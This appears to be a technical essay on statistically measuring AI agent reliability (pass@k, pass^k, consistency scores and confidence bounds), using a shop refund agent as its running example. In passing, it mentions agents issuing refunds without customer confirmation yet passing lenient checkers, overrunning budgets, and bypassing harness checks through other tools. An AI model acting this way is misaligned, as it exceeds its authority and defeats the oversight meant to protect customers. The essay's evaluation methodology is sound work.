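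Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the chain rule. They propose three layers of checks. The first checks the plan before the agent observes the world, the second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and the third checks the actions during execution. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption of the next. In their example, a care robot must visit several rooms, and the second layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. This position paper reports no test of the architecture. Anyone applying it would first need to estimate the layers' probabilities from records that are not independent of one another, which the paper lists as an open problem.

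Bhardwaj's first paper assumed conditional independence between agents. The sequel tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and finance tasks, 6,000 for each of three pairings of models, using only code to check the results. In one pairing, both agents ran the same model and the second worked on the first one's output. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

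Multiplying the two agents' separate rates can underestimate or overestimate reliability, depending on what the second agent is for. If the agents form a chain, so that a task needs both to succeed, multiplication predicts success on 38% of tasks, but both succeeded on 60%, close to the maximum that the separate rates allow. If the second agent is a backup, so that a task fails only when both do, multiplication predicts less than half of the joint failures that occurred. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that positive dependence has these opposite effects, although they later warn in general terms against multiplying reliabilities when components share a model. The warning is right for backups and reviewers, but for a chain multiplication errs on the safe side by underestimating reliability.

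Replacing one agent's model with a different one weakened the association but did not remove it. With models from two vendors, both agents still failed 79% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment does not show whether the association weakened because the models were of a different kind or because of this difference in ability. Bhardwaj and his co-authors ran the published tests of the framework and also wrote the sequel's contracts and scoring code. Other groups cited in the sequel have also reported correlated failures, so the broader finding that agents can fail together has wider support.

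Estimating the dependence from pairs of components and fitting a standard statistical model can give the wrong answer. The sequel gives an example with two hypothetical systems of three components. In both, each component succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, but all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. The systems therefore cannot be distinguished using data on single components and pairs alone. In simulations of the second system, a 95% lower bound from the fitted model was valid in 36% of repetitions with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

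Where nobody has run the whole system, the paper instead computes the lowest success rate compatible with the measured joint successes. For four components on 717 tasks, the data on single components and pairs gave a minimum of 24.6%. Adding the data on triples raised it to 41.2%, against an observed success rate of 53.3%. The shop's developer can more easily run the refund conversation from beginning to end and count how often the whole conversation meets the constraint. This requires no assumption about how the steps depend on one another.

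### When a check outside the model makes a constraint hard

The shop can also enforce the refund rule in the harness, with code that holds each refund command until the customer presses a "confirm" button for that amount. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a general form of this approach, in which the system's owner signs policies and software enforces them deterministically when the agent tries to act. It contrasts this with contracts that offer statistical guarantees. Song also wants software outside the model to enforce the limits of an agent's authority.

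Such a check makes the constraint hard only if four conditions hold. Every route to the action has to pass through the check, so an agent that can also reach the payment system through a general web tool can bypass it. The check has to run before the action takes effect, and if the check itself crashes, the refund must stay blocked. Most importantly, the code must be able to decide from the information it has whether the action is allowed. A button press, a refund limit and a list of permitted tools all meet this last condition.

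Spending limits are another good candidate. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other questions for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000, because nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. Ye and Tan propose contracts that cap tokens, calls, time and money, and that end the work when any cap is reached. They point out that telling a model its budget in the prompt is not enough, since models often exceed tight budgets. A counter can stop the next call, but the current one may already have gone over the cap, because the number of tokens a call uses is known only afterwards. Here, too, the published tests are by the people who proposed the method.

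An external check can prevent an action but cannot make the model take one. If the agent never asks for confirmation, the check blocks every refund, including those owed to customers with broken kettles. The shop therefore also needs a probabilistic constraint on how often customers receive a refund when they are entitled to it and confirm it. A check that looks at one action at a time also cannot enforce equal refusal rates, because no individual refusal breaks that constraint.

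The problem is harder when no procedure can reliably decide whether a trial met the constraint. Suppose the shop has no button and customers confirm in their own words. A person or a program must then decide whether "fine, whatever, if that's all you can do" means yes. If another language model decides, the code can still guarantee that no refund goes out unless that model records a yes, but it cannot guarantee that the customer agreed.

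The effect on a measurement is easy to calculate. Let s be the probability that the checker flags a real violation and f the probability that it flags a trial with no violation. The share of trials that it flags is then

vs + (1 − v)f

where v is the true violation rate. With v at 0.5%, s at 90% and f at 3%, the checker flags 3.4% of trials, and 87% of those flags are false alarms. Even an agent that never broke the rule would show a rate of 3%, so no agent could pass a test with a threshold of 1%. A human who reviews the flagged trials can remove the false alarms, but the violations that the checker missed stay hidden.

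In principle the developer can correct for these errors, since v = (flagged share − f) / (s − f). But when violations are rare, a small error in f causes a large relative error in v. If the real false-alarm rate were 3% but she believed it was 2.5%, she would estimate v at 1.1%, about twice the true value. She also has to measure s and f on inputs like the ones in the test, and measure them again if the model behind the checker changes. The specification should therefore name the checker's version as well as the agent's.

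Using such a checker as a gate has similar limits. On the same figures, it would let through 10% of premature refunds, reducing their rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, and would wrongly block 3% of legitimate ones. This assumes that the checker catches 90% of the violations this agent commits. If the agent and checker run the same model, both may treat "just give me my money back" as consent, and the checker would then miss those violations.

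Even careful human readers may disagree about whether a reply breaks a requirement such as "the agent must not mislead the customer", so there is no settled answer against which to measure s and f. The shop can replace part of the requirement with narrower constraints that code can check, for example that any price in the reply must match the order record. A reply can meet all of these constraints and still mislead by leaving something out. For the rest of the requirement, the shop can only limit how often a named panel or model, following written instructions, labels a reply misleading.

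## Measuring consistency with pass@k, pass^k and agreement across runs

Suppose the shop's developer runs each of 100 test tasks several times. A trial succeeds if the customer receives exactly what she is owed, after confirming it, and no other record changes. The agent succeeds in 70% of all trials. The developer cannot tell from this average whether the agent fails now and then on every task or always gets the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. If it fails now and then on every task, a customer whose request fails has a fair chance of success when she tries again. If it always fails on the same 30, trying again is useless, but the shop could send those kinds of request to a human.

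Let θ be the probability that a single trial of a given task succeeds. If k trials of the task are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ, and all of them succeed with probability θᵏ. Pass@k is the average of the first probability over tasks, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average of the second. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate.

Pass@k became a standard score for models that write code after Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass@k suits uses like this, where somebody can recognise a success and failures do little harm. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time, such as customer service. A shop cannot discard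 a failed conversation, because by then it has paid out £40 in error or the customer has left without her refund.

### Estimating both measures from a batch of trials

The developer does not know θ, only that a task succeeded in c of n trials. The simplest method is to replace θ with c/n, which gives the plug-in estimates (c/n)ᵏ and 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. For k of 2 or more, the first is biased upward and the second downward.

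An unbiased estimate follows from counting. If the developer picks any k of her n trials in advance, the probability that all k succeed is θᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k trials from n, and in C(c, k) of them every trial is a success. The share C(c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore an average over all possible picks, each of which has a probability θᵏ of containing only successes. The expected value of the share is then also θᵏ. The same argument applied to the n − c failures gives the probability that all k trials fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds. For one task, then,

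pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, k) is zero if a is smaller than k. The developer averages each estimate over her tasks. She needs at least k trials per task.

If the broken-kettle task succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.7³, or 34.3%. For pass@3, the unbiased estimate is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%, and the plug-in estimate is 97.3%.

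The bias can become much larger when k is close to n. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, the probability that 20 trials all succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages about 26%. The average is too high because a lucky batch with 19 or 20 successes raises the estimate far more than an unlucky batch lowers it.

### Two agents with the same average

The two agents from the opening example have the same average success rate but very different scores at k = 8.

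| | Succeeds 70% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@8 | 0.9999 | 0.70 |
| pass^8 | 0.058 | 0.70 |

In eight attempts at any task, the first agent will almost certainly succeed at least once and fail at least once. The second agent will get the same result on every attempt at a given task.

These agents mark the two ends of the possible range. Pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k, and at most the average success rate itself. The upper bound holds because θᵏ is never larger than θ. For k = 2, the lower bound follows from the definition of variance, since the average of θ² equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ across tasks. That variance is 0 for the first agent, so its pass^2 is 0.49, and 0.21 for the second, so its pass^2 is 0.70. For larger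 k, the lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve θᵏ bends upwards, so spreading the success rates out around the same mean raises the average of θᵏ.

Where pass^k falls between these limits therefore shows how concentrated an agent's failures are on particular tasks. If pass^k is close to the average success rate, the agent mostly fails on the same tasks each time. If it is close to the average raised to the power k, the failures are spread evenly across tasks, so choosing different tasks will not avoid them.

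### What τ-bench found in 2024

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench from two simulated businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, code compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

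The best model in 2024, gpt-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. This drew attention because an agent that usually succeeded would fail at least once in eight attempts on most tasks. But the failures were also spread very unevenly across tasks. If all 115 retail tasks had been equally hard for the model, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%.

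The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the trials differed largely because the customer phrased the same request differently. This setup suits a shop that wants to know how its agent copes with the variety of real customers. A developer who wants to isolate the agent's own randomness would have to fix the customer's messages, which is difficult in a long conversation because a prewritten message may not fit what the agent has just said.

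Neither measure can be more reliable than the checker that decides whether each trial passes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass, because the final database would be the same. This is the violation the shop cares about, so its developer would need to score every trial with the checker named in her specification and then calculate pass^k from those verdicts.

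### Thinkingbox and the choice of estimator

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report a larger test of the same kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It uses Thinkingbox, a simulated environment with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for 10,140 trials per model, at a temperature of 1 where the API allowed it. Code compared the final database with the required one, and for 30 tasks a language model also judged the agent's last message.

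| Model | Average success rate | At least one of 20 trials passed | pass^20 as published | All 20 trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 8.7% |

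GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real examples of the two imaginary agents. Their average success rates differ by only one percentage point, but Astra passed all 20 trials on 231 tasks and none on 147, while Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on 68 tasks and none on 31. A company that could try a task several times and recognise the right result would do better with Kimi-K3. A company that wanted to run a fixed list of jobs unsupervised would prefer Astra, after removing the jobs it always fails.

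The two right-hand columns should be the same if pass^20 is estimated without bias. With 20 trials and k = 20, the unbiased formula gives 1 for a task that the model passed in every trial and 0 for any other, so its average is the share of tasks passed in every trial. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate instead, as they explain in an appendix. For GPT-5.2, it gives 11.75%, which is over a third higher than the actual share of 8.7% (44 of 507 tasks).

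They chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish a task that passed 19 times from one that never passed. This is a weakness when comparing poor models such as Grok-4.3, which had no task with a perfect record. But the plug-in estimate makes agents look more reliable than they are, which is worse for a buyer than understating their reliability. A smaller k would be a better solution. With 19 successes in 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 75%, which clearly separates that task from one that always fails.

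The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals 241/507, the share of tasks it passed on every run, so it does not seem to be a plug-in estimate. Under the plug-in formula, a single task with 19 successes would have raised the figure to 47.6%, and the model had 160 tasks with mixed results. The headline comparison between Opus 5 at 47.5% and Kimi-K3 at 17.6% therefore appears to mix two estimators. If only tasks passed on every run count, Kimi-K3 scores 13.4%, so the gap is wider than the paper reports.

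### How errors in the test carry over

A checker's errors affect pass^k more than they affect an average pass rate, because one wrong verdict can change the result for a set of k trials. In section three's example, the checker flagged 3% of trials that contained no violation. If those errors are independent, the checker would give a perfect agent a pass^8 of 0.97⁸, or 78%, and a pass^20 of 54%.

A lenient checker can distort the results even more. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly after at least one tool call that changed a record. A checker that tested only for those two signs would have accepted these trials. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task and such a checker also accepts 81% of its failures. The agent's true pass^8 is 0.4%, but its measured pass^8 would be about 45%.

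The simulated customer is another source of error. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its messages for material claims that neither the task nor the earlier conversation supported. They flagged 6.3% of the messages overall, but 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 0.4% in those with Qwen3.6-27B. Two human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, some failures counted against an agent may have started with an unsupported claim from the simulated customer, and this could lower some models' scores more than others'.

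Li and colleagues also count API errors as failed trials. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what customers experience, since a customer doesn't care why her refund failed. But the score would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model behaves when the API works. The developer should record these errors separately so that she can calculate the score both ways.

### Measures that reward consistent failure

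Pass^k rises only when an agent succeeds. Other measures ask whether repeated trials agree with one another, whatever the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency for a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of trials that succeeded, and average it over tasks. The score is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. It is closely related to agreement between pairs of trials. Two independent trials give the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)².

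The agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.16, and the one that either always or never succeeds on each task scores 1. An agent that fails every trial of every task also scores 1, although its pass^k is zero. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to measure reliability separately from capability. They argue that an agent which fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks is easier to debug and to deploy with safeguards than one that fails on different tasks from run to run.

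The argument holds only if the tasks that always fail are identifiable. The developer can see from a test which ones those are, but the shop's next customer will bring a request that wasn't in the test, and somebody has to judge whether it resembles the ones the agent can't handle. The agent's own confidence is of limited help. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was, and found that on one of their two benchmarks newer models were no better than older ones, or even worse, at giving higher confidence to tasks they had solved than to tasks they had failed.

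Outcome consistency also compares only verdicts. If the agent refunds the £40 without asking in one trial and refuses a refund that the customer is owed in another, the two trials count as agreeing because both failed. If a task's answer key is wrong, a competent agent fails every time, and the task gets a perfect consistency score. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

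### A study of 15 models and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on those 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant has to browse the web, run code and work with files. They ran every task five times at a temperature of zero, but used the default settings for reasoning models, which don't let users set a temperature. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and changed data formats. They combined consistency, robustness to these changes and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence into a single reliability score, and reported safety separately.

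Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months in which the models appeared, but the reliability score improved only a little. Outcome consistency was among the weakest components of that score. The tests used a temperature of zero, which removes a major source of variation, so the results may overstate the consistency of agents run at higher temperatures.

The first version of the study contained a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which the final version corrects. The old formula is still in Princeton's *Methodology*, the documentation for the website where the group publishes its scores. Pass-or-fail results with a success rate of p always have a variance of p(1 − p), apart from a correction for the number of trials. The old formula treated p(1 − p) as the largest possible variance, divided the variance of a task's results by it, and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five trials,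 the ratio is about 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the formula gave a negative number, which the method rounded up to zero.

The old formula therefore gave a task with mixed results a zero, whether it succeeded in four of five trials or in three. It measured only the share of tasks on which all five trials agreed. The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the variance at a success rate of one half, and gives these two tasks scores of 0.36 and 0.04.

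That number is still meaningful if readers know what it measures. *New Paper*, the group's own summary of the first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. These scores are best read as the share of tasks on which all five trials agreed. The website's score for one agent, Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, fits this reading, since 0.423 is 11 out of 26 tasks. With an added model and the corrected formula, the final version of the study still concludes that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

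The corrected formula has a smaller problem. It overestimates consistency by 4θ(1 − θ)/n on average, where θ is the task's probability of success and n is the number of trials. With five trials, a task that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The developer can avoid this bias by calculating the share of pairs of trials that agree, doubling it and subtracting 1.

Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The way the measure treats failure could also produce this pattern. A weak model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.81, five times the score of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the models on tasks where their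 success rates are similar.

### Paths and resources

Two trials can reach the same outcome through different steps. Rabanser and colleagues call agreement between the steps of different trials "trajectory consistency" and measure it in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second compares the order of the actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1.

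Suppose that in one trial the shop's agent looks up the order, asks the customer and then issues the refund, and that in another it looks up the order, issues the refund and then asks. The first measure gives a perfect score because both trials contain the same three actions, even though the second trial breaks the shop's rule. The second measure gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes. But swapping two harmless lookups would lower the score by just as much. A low score shows that the order varies, and the developer still has to check whether the variation matters.

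In the study, agents chose similar types of action from one trial to the next, but the order of those actions varied much more. The variation in order is more worrying for the shop because its rule is about order. This doesn't show that agents with varying paths break rules more often, and varied paths can be useful in open-ended work, according to the study. Path measures are most useful to auditors, who have to explain how an agent reached a decision as well as what it decided.

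Resource consistency concerns cost, time and the number of calls. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across trials by the mean. The score is exp(−r), where r is the average of these ratios. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is 0.61. In the paper's example, an agent answers a request with 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls one time, and with 50,000 tokens and 47 calls another time. Such an agent may be hard to budget for even if it is correct both times.

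The study and the website describe these measures differently. According to Princeton's website, the path comparison covers only successful trials and the resource comparison covers all of them. The paper's main table compares the paths of all trials, and its appendix limits the resource comparison to successful ones. The choice of trials can change the score considerably, because failing agents often give up early or repeat the same steps. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore say which trials it includes.

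Combining these scores can hide how consistent an agent's outcomes are, which is what a buyer most needs to know. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, paths and resources. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku entry, which predates the correction, an outcome consistency of 0.42 becomes an overall consistency of 0.66, because the agent's paths and resource use varied less than its outcomes. An agent that takes similar steps at a similar cost each time would look fairly consistent even if it were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For the refund rule, the developer should look at the outcomes alone.

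### Longer tasks

Adding steps to a task lowers the chance that a trial succeeds, and repeating the task lowers the chance that every trial does. If a task has m steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, all k trials succeed with probability qᵐᵏ. With ten steps at 99% each, a single trial succeeds 90% of the time, but pass^8 is only 45%. With fifty such steps, a single trial succeeds 61% of the time and pass^8 is below 2%. An agent that seems adequate on short tasks can therefore be almost useless for unattended long ones, even if the individual steps are no harder.

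Real results follow this pattern only loosely, since steps differ in difficulty and agents can sometimes repair a mistake. In Thinkingbox, the average retail task needs 4.4 actions, the average car-insurance task 4.7 and the average hotel-booking task 8.8. Li and colleagues compared 14 models by domain, before any further training on such tasks. The models succeeded in 59% of retail trials and 40% of booking trials, but in only 33% of car-insurance trials, so length was not the main difficulty in car insurance. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the routines of online shopping better.

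GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from simple lookups to problems that require several tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that all models were less accurate on the harder levels, but outcome consistency showed no common trend. The measure itself could explain some of this, because consistency is high when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and lower when its results vary. As a task gets harder, consistency would therefore fall and then rise again, while pass^k would keep falling.

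Agents also used resources less consistently on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Some of that variation comes from changes in web pages and search results between attempts. Two attempts at a web task are therefore not strictly repeated trials unless the tester uses saved copies of the pages.

### Where k should come from

People can make the same agent look reliable or unreliable by choosing a different k for pass^k. If an agent has even a small chance of failing each task, its pass^k falls towards zero as k grows. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on each task has a pass^8 of 99.2%, a pass^1000 of 37% and a pass^10,000 of less than 0.01%.

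The choice of k can reverse a comparison of two agents by pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 72.9% at k = 3 and 65.6% at k = 4. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 70% at both, so it loses at k = 3 and wins at k = 4. The same thing happens with real models. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra passed all 20 trials on almost three times as many tasks. The choice of 20 trials is arbitrary, as was the choice of 8 in τ-bench.

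The objection is sound when k is chosen by convention, but much weaker when k is the number of successes in a row that a particular use requires. Suppose a company has an agent prepare the same expenses report every month and nobody checks the results until the end of the year. The company needs twelve successes in a row, so k is 12. If it wants a 95% chance of a faultless year, the agent must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/12), or 99.57%, each time, which allows about one failure in 235 attempts. The agent would almost certainly fail at some point in a thousand years, but that is irrelevant to the company's requirement.

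The choice of k also depends on how closely people supervise the agent. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person, who reviews each output before it takes effect, from agents that act on their own. If the company's accountant checks the report every month, a failure takes some of her time, and the agent is never used more than once between checks. If she can ask for three drafts and pick the right one, pass@3 describes her situation better than pass^k does for any k.

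Pass^k is often not the relevant number for the shop, because it describes repetition of the same task, while the shop's thousand conversations a day come from different customers with different problems. If each conversation is a fresh draw from the shop's mix of tasks, the probability that k of them all succeed is the average success rate raised to the power k, whether or not the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The two agents with an average of 70% have pass^8 values of 6% and 70%, but each has the same 6% chance of satisfying eight randomly chosen customers in a row. Pass^8 would matter to a customer who returns eight times with the same kind of request.

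The best way to publish results is to give the number of successes for each task. From these counts, a reader can calculate pass@k, pass^k or outcome consistency for any k up to the number of trials, and can see whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. Extrapolating to a larger k is much riskier. For example, a perfect record over 20 trials does not justify a claim about 1,000.

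The calculation for the expenses report also assumes that the chance of success is the same in all twelve months. A tester who runs all her trials in one afternoon estimates pass^12 for the system as it is that afternoon, but the provider may change the system during the year.

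## How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the provider changes nothing while the shop's developer tests her agent. She draws n complaints at random from August's, runs one trial on each, and sees no violation. If the agent's average violation rate is v, a clean record like this has a probability of (1 − v)ⁿ. She can rule out every rate for which that probability is below 5%. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies (1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, so

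v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because ln 0.05 is close to −3. To bring the bound down to 1%, the developer needs 299 trials without a violation (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). The shop's limit of 0.5% requires 598.

The 95% means that an agent which breaks the rule more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. It is not the probability that her agent's violation rate is below 1%, which also depends on what she believed before the test. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every violation. If it catches 90% of them, she needs 332 trials with no detected violations to support the same claim.

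A short run of trials without a failure supports only a weak claim about pass^k, the probability that k trials of a task all succeed. For pass^8 to be at least 0.9 on one task, each trial must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9^(1/8), or 98.7%. At exactly that rate, the probability that n trials all succeed is 0.9^(n/8), which first drops below 5% at n = 228, so supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes 228 trials without a failure. Twenty such trials put the 95% lower confidence bound at only 30% for pass^8 and 5% for pass^20. When a model in Thinkingbox passed all 20 trials of a task, that record alone was therefore compatible with a 5% chance of passing another 20.

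### Allowing for some failures

If x of n trials break the rule, the binomial distribution gives an exact interval for the violation rate. The upper limit u is the rate at which x or fewer violations would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit l is the rate at which x or more would:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σᵢ₌ₓⁿ C(n, i) lⁱ (1 − l)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 violations in 300 trials runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the developer claims only that the violation rate is at most some value, only the upper limit matters. The whole 5% chance of error can then be assigned to that side, which lowers the limit to 2.6%.

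The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events. For 3 violations in 300 runs, it has a negative lower limit (−0.1% to 2.1%), and for no violations it has zero width. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, mainly uses the Wilson interval, which avoids both faults, and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for formal guarantees. The Wilson interval is usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time.

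A test that allows no violations also rejects many good agents. The developer can allow a few violations if she runs more trials. Each test in this table has at most a 5% chance of approving an agent with a 1% violation rate.

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

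The shop's specification also limits violations to 2% on each of 40 difficult wordings. With no violations allowed, this takes 149 trials per wording, or 5,960 in all. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% on every wording, a twentieth of the limit, would pass on all 40 only 0.3% of the time. If the developer allows up to two violations in 313 trials per wording, the same agent passes 85% of the time, but she has to run 12,520 trials. An agent that exceeds 2% on any wording has at most a 5% chance of approval, because it must pass on that wording to be approved.

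The cost of such a test depends on the price of each run. Bhardwaj paid $227 for 7,605 trials, about 3 cents each, but estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15. The larger test would cost about $370 at 3 cents a run and about $190,000 at $15 a run.

### Twenty trials on each of fifty tasks

So far each trial has used a freshly drawn complaint. If the developer instead runs 20 trials on each of 50 complaints, she has 1,000 results but only 50 complaints. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Let θ be the probability of success on a task, B the variance of θ between tasks, and W the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the variance within tasks. With m tasks and K trials of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

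√((B + W/K) / m)

More trials per task reduce only the second term. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, B is zero and the 1,000 trials are as informative as 1,000 independent ones. If it always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, W is zero and the 1,000 trials are only as informative as 50 independent ones.

Most agents fall in between. Suppose the average success rate is 90%, with B = 0.03 and W = 0.06. The standard error is then 2.6 percentage points, whereas treating the trials as independent would give 0.9. The 1,000 trials give the same precision as about 136 independent ones, and even unlimited trials of the same 50 tasks would give no more precision than 150 independent ones.

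The loss of precision is greater when no violations are found. If 1,000 trials, 20 on each of 50 complaints, produce no violations, the formula for independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate. But the agent may always break the rule on some kinds of complaint and never on others, in which case 20 trials of the same complaint provide no more evidence than one. Unless the developer knows how violations are distributed across complaints, the upper bound for complaints in general is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

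Tasks can come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. Ten rewordings of one complaint about a kettle also form a group.

Whether B matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the US standards institute's February 2026 report, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the 95% interval is 88.5% to 91.5% for the 50 tasks themselves, where B does not enter the calculation, and 85% to 95% for complaints in general. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

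If new tasks cost nothing, a developer who wants to know about complaints in general should run each task once and spend the whole budget on new tasks. But somebody has to write each task and check its answer. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

K = √((W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of a trial))

If the variance within tasks (W) is twice the variance between tasks (B), and a new task costs as much as 50 trials, she should run each task 10 times. She also needs repeated trials to support any claim about individual tasks, such as the limit on each difficult wording.

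Official guidance follows the same reasoning but doesn't set a number of runs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guideline in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and that they should be a basic requirement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several trials per item and a power calculation to set the number of items. It doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and the refund rule needs both kinds of test.

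### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution representing the tester's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with this kind of analysis. Their default prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely on each task. After c successes in N trials, the estimated success rate for that task is (c + 1)/(N + 2). The method averages these estimates over tasks and gives an interval for the average.

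The study ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of mathematics problems and counted the trials needed before the ranking settled. On the HMMT'25 competition problems, its method took about 44 trials on average and pass@k about 70. The comparison favours the study's method, because the reference ranking was based on that method's own score after 80 trials. With the default prior, that score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, whereas pass@k measures something else.

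The default prior is harmless for ranking but misleading for estimating rare violations. In the earlier example of 1,000 clean trials on 50 tasks, it gives an estimated violation rate of 1/22 on every task, so the average is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 5.7%. Yet if the true average were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no violations in those trials would be less than 5%. The estimate is too high because the prior sets the expected violation rate at 50% for each task separately, and 20 trials per task are too few to outweigh that.

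A hierarchical model avoids the problem by estimating from the data how success rates vary between tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute offers such models in a package called HiBayES, and NIST's report demonstrates a related method. NIST found that this approach often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

### Comparing two versions

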